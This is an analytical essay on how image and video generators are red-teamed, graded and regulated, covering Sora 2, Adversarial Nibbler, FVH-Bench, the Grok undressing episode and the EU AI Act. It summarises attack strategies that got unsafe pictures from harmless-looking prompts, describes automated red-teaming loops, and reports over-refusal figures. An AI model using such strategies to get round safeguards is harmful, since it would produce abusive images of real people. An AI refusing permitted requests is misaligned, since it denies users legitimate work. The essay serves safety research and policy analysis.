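When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, later renamed characters. This record of consent meant that OpenAI didn't need a classifier to predict whether, for example, a neighbour in an uploaded photograph had agreed. OpenAI also blocked text prompts for public figures and restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people. Classifiers scanned frames, captions and audio transcripts, with additional checks for nudity, graphic violence and fraud when a real person appeared.

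The system still has to recognise people who never registered, and it failed to do so with Bryan Cranston, whose likeness appeared in videos without his consent. OpenAI then tightened the safeguards in cooperation with him, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. Dead people can't opt in, and OpenAI left it to their families to object. After complaints from relatives, including Martin Luther King Jr.'s family, it let estates ask it to stop the use of a historical figure's likeness, as Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* describes.

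By March 2026, the rule for living people had loosened too. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could animate photographs of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had consented. A harasser could falsely declare this. OpenAI partly offset the risk by placing stricter limits on these videos than on those made with registered characters, and even stricter ones if anyone in the photograph looked young. People who had registered kept stronger rights and could withdraw permission at any time and see every video that included them, even other users' drafts.

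None of these safeguards is in operation today. One day after that announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close the product to save computing power and narrow its focus. The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* lists September 24, 2026 as the shutdown date for the models and API. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that Sora might return. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of the reporting, OpenAI was negotiating to let a film start-up adapt Sora and sell services based on it, but the two sides had not settled whether the start-up would receive the weights. If the start-up receives them, it will have to build its own checks or license OpenAI's, because the consent records and monitors were not part of the model.

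## Red-teaming image generators

Red-teaming is the organised search for requests that make an image generator produce violations. Every failure rate a company publishes depends on which requests its testers tried. Testers first write down what counts as a violation, for example "a realistic picture of a serious injury that the user did not ask for". They look for requests that produce one, judge the resulting pictures, and give the failures to developers, who retrain the model, add a filter or change how the system rewrites prompts. The testers then repeat the process with new requests, because a developer can block the old ones without fixing anything else. They should also rerun some harmless requests, since the quickest fix is often to make the system refuse more.

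Red-teaming continues after release. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, from the Tech Coalition, an industry body, describes repeating the tests when a model or product feature changes materially and using misuse seen after launch to plan later rounds.

### What changes when the output is a picture

An image generator can produce a harmful image from an innocent prompt. OpenAI calls this spurious content and gives the example of a model that draws real guns when asked for toy ones. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI acknowledged that its early testing of DALL·E 2 covered such failures only thinly and that much more red-teaming was needed. Testers can't find these failures by looking for suspicious prompts, so a person or a program has to examine the images.

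Uploaded photographs make the search much larger, because testers have to combine them with the instructions. A hundred instructions and a hundred photographs make 10,000 possible requests.

Pictures can also do more damage than the same content in words. For *FVH-Bench*, the benchmark of pictures that are harmful because of how people can use them, five raters compared 100 generated pictures with text versions. They judged the pictures more useful for every kind of harm, especially for fabricated evidence and fake app or website screens.

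Finally, one acceptable picture is weak evidence that a prompt is safe, because a generator starts each picture from fresh noise and the same prompt can produce a violation the next time.

### How a 1% failure rate adds up

If each picture has an independent probability $p$ of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

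| Failure rate per picture | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

At a 1% rate, someone has an even chance of success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails 1% of the time, or that one prompt in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating one randomly chosen prompt a hundred times has only a 1% chance of producing a failure, while trying a hundred different prompts still has a 63% chance. Testers can distinguish the two cases by generating several pictures from each prompt. Blocking a few requests may be enough in the second case, but the first calls for a change to the model or a check on every finished picture.

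By the same arithmetic, if none of $n$ independent pictures breaks the rules, we can rule out only failure rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For example, a team that generates 300 pictures without a violation can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%.

### An open competition

Companies often keep their red-teaming private, so outsiders can't see what the testers tried. From July to October 2023, Quaye and colleagues ran a public competition to find prompts that looked safe but produced unsafe pictures. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. If each picture had a 1% chance of being unsafe, about 11% of prompts that returned 12 pictures would produce at least one unsafe picture. Participants labelled each picture they submitted with the kind of harm, the group it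 targeted and the strategy they had used. They also rewrote the prompt to describe what the picture actually showed.

Five professional raters checked every submission, which earned a fifth of a point for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. Participants whose submissions were more varied got a higher multiplier. Quaye and colleagues paid professionals because they thought it unethical to make participants check one another's disturbing pictures.

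Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted pairs of prompt and picture, 1,518 in total. One participant tried about 7,000 prompts and contributed more than a third of the submissions, so Quaye and colleagues used only a sample of this person's work in their analysis. Judging by website statistics, more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa.

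In half of the submissions, participants reported no particular strategy. In others, they exploited harmless things that resemble harmful ones, phrases with a second meaning in some culture, or the models' tendency to ignore negation. The words most closely associated with sexual pictures were mostly illustrators' names and terms for artistic styles. A filter could hardly block those, since they are common in ordinary users' prompts.

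The raters often disagreed with the participants about what was harmful:

| Kind of harm | Pictures labelled by participants | Confirmed by at least one rater | Confirmed by at least three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

(The middle column can exceed the first because raters sometimes saw a harm that the participant hadn't marked.)

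A majority vote works well for nudity, but it would remove almost all stereotyping from the results. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds shape what they see as a stereotype, and note that their raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Some participants may also have labelled loosely, since submissions counted towards a leaderboard. I would still hesitate to dismiss 400 reports just because a small professional panel didn't recognise the problem.

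### Letting models do the searching

Red-teaming by hand is slow, and few people will write 7,000 prompts. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with two small models that process both text and images. One writes a prompt, and the generator makes a picture from it. The other scores the prompt and the picture separately, and the first uses these scores and a record of earlier successes to write its next prompt. An attempt gets credit for a harmful picture but loses some if the prompt sounds harmful. The method doesn't need access to the generator's weights, so it can also test commercial services.

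It found more violations overall than earlier automated methods on four open generators. Two of these were versions of Stable Diffusion with added safety measures, and the earlier methods succeeded less often on them than on the unprotected Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell. The protected versions were also much older, so the safety measures may not explain the whole difference.

Automated search is good at trying many variations, but it is guided by its judge's scores, so it can't find a harm that the judge doesn't detect. In the public competition, participants used strategies that the organisers hadn't listed in advance. It would be sensible to have people find new kinds of failure and to use models to measure how common each one is.

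*FVH-Bench* tests current products with a fixed set of requests instead of a search. Language models drafted 750 requests for pictures that would help someone deceive or injure others, such as a cheerful cartoon poster giving children dangerous advice about medicine. At least four of five human reviewers had to approve each request, and 669 remained. Three language models then scored, from 1 to 5, how fully the pictures from eleven generators carried out the harmful requests. These are the results for five of the generators:

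| Generator | Refused | Pictures scoring above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 2.7% | 24.8% |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.5% | 16.6% |

The generator that refused most often also produced the largest number of complete harmful pictures, and the one that refused least often produced the fewest. Across all eleven generators, harm scores were strongly correlated with how well the pictures followed their prompts (rank correlation 0.96). Wan 2.7 Image scored lower on harm than GPT Image 2 because it is worse at drawing what people ask for, not because it is more careful. A developer who improves lettering and layout should therefore expect worse results on a test like this, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

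### When the grader is wrong

Nobody can look at every picture from a large automated test, so most studies use a model as the grader. Write $p$ for the share of pictures that really break the rules, $s$ for the grader's recall, and $f$ for the share of acceptable pictures that it flags by mistake. The test then reports a failure rate of

$$p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Quaye and colleagues compared a set of proprietary classifiers with the raters, counting a picture as safe if at least three of the five raters did. The classifiers caught 86% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so the classifiers labelled 64% of the competition's pictures unsafe, compared with the raters' 71%.

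The errors wouldn't cancel out on a safer generator. If only 1% of its pictures broke the rules, a grader with the same error rates would flag about 13%. False alarms should be rarer on ordinary pictures than on ones that participants chose because they looked harmful. But even with false alarms on 2% of acceptable pictures, the grader would flag 2.8% of all pictures, almost three times the true rate. Testers can reduce this problem by having people check the flagged pictures, though that won't find the violations the grader missed.

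The classifiers did much worse at judging prompts. They caught only 31% of the prompts that raters considered unsafe, often because the raters recognised a harmful intention behind harmless wording. An attack counts as successful only if the prompt is safe and the picture is unsafe, so missing unsafe prompts raises the count. About 31% of the submissions succeeded by the raters' labels, compared with about 53% by the classifiers' labels, even though the classifiers found fewer unsafe pictures.

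Ma, Han and colleagues used three automatic graders, which disagreed even more. These are the success rates of three earlier methods against Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large:

| Method | Gemma 3 | LlavaGuard | Google's SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groot | 22.2% | 17.7% | 0.5% |
| ART | 45.1% | 34.4% | 1.6% |
| FLIRT | 50.1% | 43.4% | 1.3% |

FLIRT succeeds in half of its attempts according to one grader and in about one in 75 according to another. Here, the choice of grader affects the measured success rate far more than the choice of method does, and it also changes which method ranks first. A headline about how often attackers bypass a product's safeguards means little without the name of the grader and a definition of success.

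Another problem with Ma, Han and colleagues' own method is that Gemma 3 both guides the search and is one of the final graders. A search that follows Gemma's scores can end up with pictures that Gemma wrongly scores as harmful, much as reinforcement learning finds pictures that a reward model scores too highly. The results from the other two graders are therefore better evidence.

Model graders can agree closely with people when told what to look for. For *FVH-Bench*, three people rated each of 300 pictures, and the average of the three models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.94 with the human ratings, depending on the measure. The scores typically differed by 0.20 to 0.35 points. But the models were given the prompt and a note on the harm in question, and even a small difference can move a picture across the threshold of 4.

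Safety classifiers without that help did badly. Of 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful, LlavaGuard flagged 1.6% and Shieldstral, the best dedicated classifier, flagged 44.0%. Llama Guard 4 flagged 14.6% when given only the picture and 43.0% when also given the prompt. A red team that relied on LlavaGuard would report a failure rate below 2% on this set, when the true rate is 100%.

Given a general safety policy, GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% of the harmful pictures. It caught 90.8% when the workflow split the decision into specific questions about each kind of harm. It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The questions cover the five kinds of harm that the researchers used to build the test, so the questions would probably work less well on a harm nobody anticipated.

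### Pictures that testers may not make

Testers can't run this cycle for child sexual abuse images, because a successful attack is a crime. According to the UK government's factsheet on its Crime and Policing Act (2026), British law already bans creating, possessing or distributing such images, including AI-generated ones. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are "legally blocked" from testing for them or face significant legal risk, and that developers therefore can't tell when their safeguards fail. It says the same about extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

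Developers have to rely on lawful substitutes. They can measure how well a classifier recognises children in ordinary photographs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, and separately measure how well one recognises adult nudity. They can run the prompt check with the generator switched off. Researchers can also treat some harmless kinds of picture as forbidden, as Rajan and colleagues did with ImageNet, and test whether a safeguard works.

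The substitutes test each concept on its own, but a generator can combine concepts it learned separately. Suppose the check for children catches 97% of cases and the check for nudity catches 95%. Both checks should then trigger on at least 92% of abuse images, but only if those rates hold for pictures unlike any in either test set. A developer can't lawfully generate such pictures to check.

Britain has started to create an exception for authorised testers. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give them a defence when they investigate whether somebody has built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary model can produce it. The defence can cover offences involving indecent photographs of children, extreme pornography, and sharing or creating intimate images of adults without consent. An earlier version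 of the bill covered only tests of generators for child abuse images. The regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The power to make these regulations has been in force since June 29, 2026, but it protects nobody until Parliament approves the regulations and the Secretary of State then authorises each tester. Even then, section 111 will permit testing but won't require developers to do any. When the government announced the plan, some campaigners said more was needed, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

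In the United States, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued for a similar exception. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her view that current laws don't adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users, which frightens companies away from testing. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the remedy she and Stanford propose, a safe harbour from prosecution for companies that rigorously test their models. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn compares this with the Justice Department's 2022 decision to protect good-faith cybersecurity researchers, which came only after major attacks by Russian hackers.

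If the law protected testers, people who make abuse images could claim to be testing. Britain therefore requires testers to get permission in advance, which makes false claims easy to spot but excludes any researcher the government hasn't approved. A safe harbour based on how testers behave could cover more people, but prosecutors and courts would have to decide afterwards who had really been testing. I think advance permission is better for this one category, because the images can show real children and very few people need to make them.

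Even when they test for lawful content, independent researchers need accounts that the company can restrict. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to promise legal and technical protection for good-faith research that follows their rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. Such promises would help the next public competition, but companies can't grant immunity from criminal law.

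## How companies, raters and payment firms set limits

The company that runs an image generator usually writes its rules, and red-teamers measure how often the generator breaks them. Raters and judging models determine how the wording applies to particular pictures. Sites that host open-weight models also face pressure from the firms that process their payments.

### From a written policy to a label

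Suppose a history teacher asks ChatGPT for a picture of a Berlin street in 1936, hung with swastika flags, for a worksheet. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o allowed hateful symbols in an educational context, provided the picture didn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. To train a classifier on this rule, someone must first turn it into questions, such as whether the picture contains a hateful symbol, whether the context is educational, critical or neutral, and whether anything in the picture praises the movement. Raters or a judging model answer these questions for thousands of pictures, and a program combines the answers for each picture into one label. The developer can then use the labels to train a classifier, build preference pairs or score the finished system.

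For GPT-4o, OpenAI turned thousands of its outside testers' conversations into automated tests. It also generated thousands more tests from the text of its policies, to cover each part of a policy. An automatic grader checked whether the system had produced something the policy forbids or refused something it allows.

The rule can change at any of these steps. If the questions leave out educational context, every flag becomes a violation, even if the policy makes an exception for teaching. More specific questions can also make a judge more accurate, as they did for GPT-5.4 on *FVH-Bench*.

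Developers can skip the labelling and give a judging model the policy itself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes a set of policies written as prompts, covering subjects such as graphic violence and harmful body ideals. The model's interpretation of "graphic" then determines how the rule is applied. OpenAI described the set as a starting point that doesn't reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

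### What OpenAI loosened in March 2025

Before GPT-4o's image generator launched, OpenAI refused many requests for public figures, hateful symbols and racial features because it considered them too controversial or harmful. *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT's safeguards around image creation* describes how it began to allow them. OpenAI also became more permissive about borderline violence, but it refused requests for the styles of living artists and, at launch, banned edits to uploaded photographs of realistic children.

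In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the change. In a summary quoted by Willison (2025), she described a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm, and argued that AI company employees shouldn't be the ones to decide what people may create. She also argued that companies rarely consider what is lost when they refuse requests, because nobody sees the ideas and friendly exchanges that never happen.

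One objection is that OpenAI's employees still decided what was allowed, including that a president's face would be available by default and a living painter's style would not. OpenAI attributed its caution about styles to concerns in the creative community, but politicians also have concerns about how their faces are used. The opt-out for public figures works better for people with staff to manage their image than for a local official who doesn't know it exists. OpenAI also acknowledged that users could bully someone with pictures whose meaning only the victim would recognise, which no general rule on content can prevent.

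Jang's point about the cost of refusing gets support from OpenAI's own tests. The table shows what happened when OpenAI added refusals by the chat model to its checks on prompts and finished pictures:

| Test prompts | Forbidden pictures produced | Allowed requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts from outside testers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Those on violence, abuse or hate | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
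| Those on erotic content | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Prompts reflecting real-world use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On violence, abuse and hate, the chat model's refusals prevented nearly half of the remaining violations but more than doubled the number of wrongful refusals. Even under the looser policy, the system turned down a fifth of the allowed requests in this group. The testers were probing the limits, so ordinary users should be wrongly refused much less often, as the last row suggests. But a teacher who needs a picture of swastika flags is also asking for something near the limit, and the system may refuse even though the policy allows it.

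### OpenAI's rules now

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, tell users of all its services what they may not do. They are less specific about pictures than the GPT-4o rules were:

| Subject | GPT-4o image rules, March 2025 | Usage policies, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Adults allowed unless they opt out | No use of anyone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" |
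| Adult nudity | OpenAI aims to prevent erotic imagery | No clause on nudity as such; a ban on non-consensual intimate content |
| Hateful symbols in teaching | Allowed without clear praise or endorsement | No clause on symbols; bans on harassment and hate-based violence |

The likeness clause seems to allow an obvious caricature of a president but requires consent for a faked news photograph. A separate clause bans political campaigning, so a rival's campaign could not use the caricature, though a satirist could.

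The generator may refuse requests that the usage policies don't prohibit. The policies have no general ban on adult nudity, yet ChatGPT Images 2.5 blocked most sexual prompts in OpenAI's September tests. Google's and Microsoft's model cards for their generators list categories of forbidden content, but a category's name isn't enough to decide a case like the teacher's flags either.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the models in its products should behave, underlies both sets of rules. OpenAI cited the Spec when it explained why GPT-4o's image rules favour creative freedom. The image rules were still stricter than the Spec in at least one respect. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an analysis of an earlier version, the Spec allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts and completely prohibited only sexual content involving minors.

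In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The revision affects images at least indirectly, because a language model handles ChatGPT's image requests first, but it probably changes few limits. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red lines were unchanged and that the Spec as a whole was similar in practice.

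In a new passage that could matter for image generation, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. An image system comes close to doing this when it is asked for a stabbing and draws an argument instead. The warning is a good reason to tell users when the system has made this kind of substitution.

### When raters disagree

Policies leave raters to interpret words like "harmful", and raters often disagree. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) took 1,000 prompts and their pictures from Adversarial Nibbler, the public red-teaming competition. Its dataset, DIVE, contains the judgements of 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pictures twice on a five-point scale, first for how harmful they found the picture and then for how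 harmful they thought others would find it. People from 20 to 30 of the groups rated each picture.

Overall agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It would be higher for ordinary pictures, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured pictures that earlier raters had disagreed about.

The average differences between groups were small, so most of the disagreement must have been between people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a white rater, and 0.503 for a rater in the youngest age group compared with one in the oldest. The gaps by gender and ethnicity narrowed when people judged how others would feel.

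Some combinations of traits mattered more. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with other raters. If their agreement with other raters were 0.24, their agreement with one another would be about 0.33. This group and Black raters aged 28 to 43 were the only two-trait combinations whose results remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

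Small differences can still change a picture's label when only a few people rate it. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set. Of the 450 pictures chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latino and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the panel of other raters passed.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared the 637 raters with the competition's five professional raters and with two classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The professionals and both classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 pictures in the bias category, including many that the larger and more diverse group most often rated as harmful. The selection of pictures explains part of the gap for the professionals. The researchers gave priority to pictures that exactly two of the five professionals had called unsafe, so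 a majority had already passed them. The classifiers played no part in the selection, so their misses are better evidence that they fail to detect some harmful bias.

Majority voting can hide a harm that is obvious to the people it targets. Suppose a picture insults a group that makes up a share $q$ of the raters, and every member sees the insult while nobody else does. A majority of five randomly chosen raters flags the picture with probability

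$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

If each of five raters has a probability $q = 0.1$ of flagging the insult, a majority will flag it 0.9% of the time, and hiring more raters brings that closer to zero. If one flag were enough, the panel would catch the insult 41% of the time. But if each rater also flagged 5% of harmless pictures, the panel would wrongly flag 23% of them. A majority rule would remove almost all the examples of stereotyping from Adversarial Nibbler's results.

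A developer can do better by recruiting raters from the group a picture depicts, or by storing the full distribution of ratings and choosing a threshold later. With either method, the developer still has to decide whose objections should count.

### Letting the people affected decide

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a model could stand in for raters from each group. They asked a small version of Google's Gemma to rate the pictures, first without any identity and then as a member of a specific group, such as a South Asian woman in the oldest age band. Adding the identity raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and those of the actual people from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still too low for the model to replace them. Adding example ratings didn't help further. The gain was about the same for every group, so the model may have become a slightly better rater overall without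 learning anything about a particular group's views.

People affected have changed some rules by complaining, as Bryan Cranston and Martin Luther King Jr.'s family did over Sora 2. Hollywood studios also objected, according to MPR News (2025). These complaints worked, but they came from people who were famous or well organised. For bullying that only the victim would recognise, OpenAI's remedy was to report it to its help centre.

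OpenAI has also consulted outsiders before writing rules, including external organisations for its teen policies. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says it wants AI that more people can "help shape". Consultation can bring in knowledge that OpenAI's staff lack, but OpenAI alone decides which advice to follow.

### Licences, hosts and payment firms

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can suspend the account of a user who breaks its rules, but the publisher of an open-weight model has only a licence to rely on. The licence for the first Stable Diffusion models, for instance, forbade using them to exploit children or harass people, and required anyone who passed on a modified version to keep those terms. A publisher has grounds to sue someone who breaks the licence, but must first find out who made the picture, and nothing in the weights prevents the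 misuse. Hosting sites have more power, because they can remove a model from the place where most people would find it.

Civitai changed its rules several times under outside pressure. Civitai and OctoML, which generated images for Civitai, added safeguards such as a new image filter after an investigation by 404 Media (404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*).

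Payment firms later pushed Civitai to tighten its limits much further. The site first banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Even so, from May 23, 2025, users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for "Buzz", the site's currency for generating pictures, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports.

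The day before the cut-off, Civitai announced in a *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing every model and picture based on a real person. The ban covered both celebrities and private individuals, and included family-friendly pictures. Civitai said it had to remove them within the week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

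Two months earlier, OpenAI had begun allowing pictures of public figures, including harmless portraits of presidents. Another company banned such portraits that same spring as a result of negotiations over card payments.

The ban probably made abuse harder, since 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual pictures of real women and men without their consent. But it also removed satire and innocent portraits, and it couldn't affect copies of models that people had already downloaded. Payment firms don't protect consent consistently. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe refused business from sex workers while handling payments for sites that produced non-consensual AI pornography.

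Civitai has since proposed a network of thousands of communities, each running its own version of the site under its own rules, that no payment firm or government could shut down. This would prevent banks from restricting unusual tastes, but it would not protect a woman whose likeness is popular in a community she doesn't belong to.

### Who should have the last word

Her situation is the best argument for central rules. She has no say in what a stranger types, so somebody has to refuse on her behalf. A company can do so for every user at once, under a rule it publishes and has to defend. But a company also protects itself. One of the Model Spec's stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, and the safest policy for a company may be to refuse lawful pictures that would embarrass it. A company's mistake also affects every user at once, as Google found with Gemini's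 pictures of historical figures.

Advocates of user choice can answer that only the teacher knows what the flags are for. A company that guesses will often be wrong, and its mistaken refusals attract little attention. This argument is persuasive when the picture can hurt only the person who asked for it, as with gore for a horror film that nobody else has to watch. It is much weaker for pictures of real people, because a harasser can claim a good purpose as easily as a teacher can, and the person pictured suffers if the claim is false.

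Public participation could bring in people who notice harms that a company's staff and classifiers miss, and it makes the resulting rules easier to defend as fair. But people within DIVE's groups disagreed with each other, so two or three representatives can't speak for a whole group. An open consultation would favour people who are organised and have time to take part, and a majority of the public might be willing to ban a minority's art.

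These problems are smaller when many of the affected people answer a narrow question, such as whether a set of pictures of wheelchair users is demeaning. A company could afford to ask them about the few thousand pictures it uses to test a rule, though not about the millions its classifiers screen. Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50, which comes to roughly $15 for each picture in DIVE.

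## What the law forbids and what safeguards it demands

Several legislatures passed new laws in 2026, after people publicly used xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X to edit the clothes off strangers in photos. Legislators can make the companies that run image generators change their rules, which a woman whose face appears on a fake nude can't do by complaining to the company.

### Grok in the winter of 2025 to 2026

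On December 29, 2025, X released a feature for altering photographs with Grok. A user could reply to a woman's holiday photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

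X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 (Conger and colleagues say January 8). On January 14 it added technical restrictions and said nobody could use Grok's account any longer to put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis".

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, and the New York Times each estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. The CCDH's sample counts appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

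| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | A random 20,000 | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 |
| Who counted | Women, men and children | Women |
| Sexualised share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

Most of the gap comes from who each organisation counted. According to an article from The Independent on Newswav, CCDH's total included almost two million pictures of women, which is close to the newspaper's minimum. The two extra days added only about 200,000 images of any kind. Sampling error is also negligible, at less than one percentage point either way for a sample of 20,000. It matters more for CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which is based on 101 pictures in the sample, so sampling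 error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither total is a count of non-consensual intimate images. CCDH didn't see the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't judge who had agreed to an edit. It also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, many of which fall outside the law that Europe later passed.

X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. xAI maintains that it forbids users to undress real people and that its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against it. But about a week after the January 14 restrictions, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while the separate app and website still made sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok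 generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on January 15.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual fakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. These findings show that the safeguards had gaps, but not how often they failed, and some of the pictures could have been older than the latest fixes.

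### What Europe has banned

Since December 2, 2026, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists banned practices, has prohibited two more kinds of AI system. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added point (ba), on non-consensual intimate material, and point (bb), on child sexual abuse material.

Point (ba) applies to realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person in sexually explicit activity. Only the person has to look realistic, so the point covers a believable nude of a colleague even if the scene is set on the Moon, but not a cartoon of her. The recitals, which explain how to read the law, list the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. An ordinary bikini picture shows none of these, so much of what people made with Grok in January would be outside point (ba), even where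 the woman objected.

The person shown must have provided "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular picture. Posting a holiday photograph is not consent to an edited version of it, and another user can't consent on that person's behalf by ticking a box.

These conditions distinguish between the surgeon, the patient and the harasser, who each want the same picture of a woman with ink marks on her chest. The surgeon's picture shows a woman who doesn't exist, so nobody is identifiable. The patient agreed to the edit of her own photograph, and the recitals list medical simulations as a permitted use. Only the harasser's picture meets every condition. A generator can't distinguish his request from the patient's, so the easiest way to comply is to refuse both.

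Paragraph 1b excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, so point (ba) allows brightening an existing nude photograph or replacing its background.

Point (bb) applies regardless of consent, and the child need not be real, since the recitals include wholly synthetic material. The only exception is for conduct that is not "without right" because national law provides a defence for it. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives medical and scientific purposes as examples. The recitals add red-teaming to check a system's compliance, but a tester's protection still depends on national law.

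### When a missing safeguard breaks the law

Paragraph 1a limits who can break these prohibitions. A provider, meaning a company that releases a system, breaks them if making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. A provider of a general-purpose system breaks them only if two conditions hold together:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
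2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

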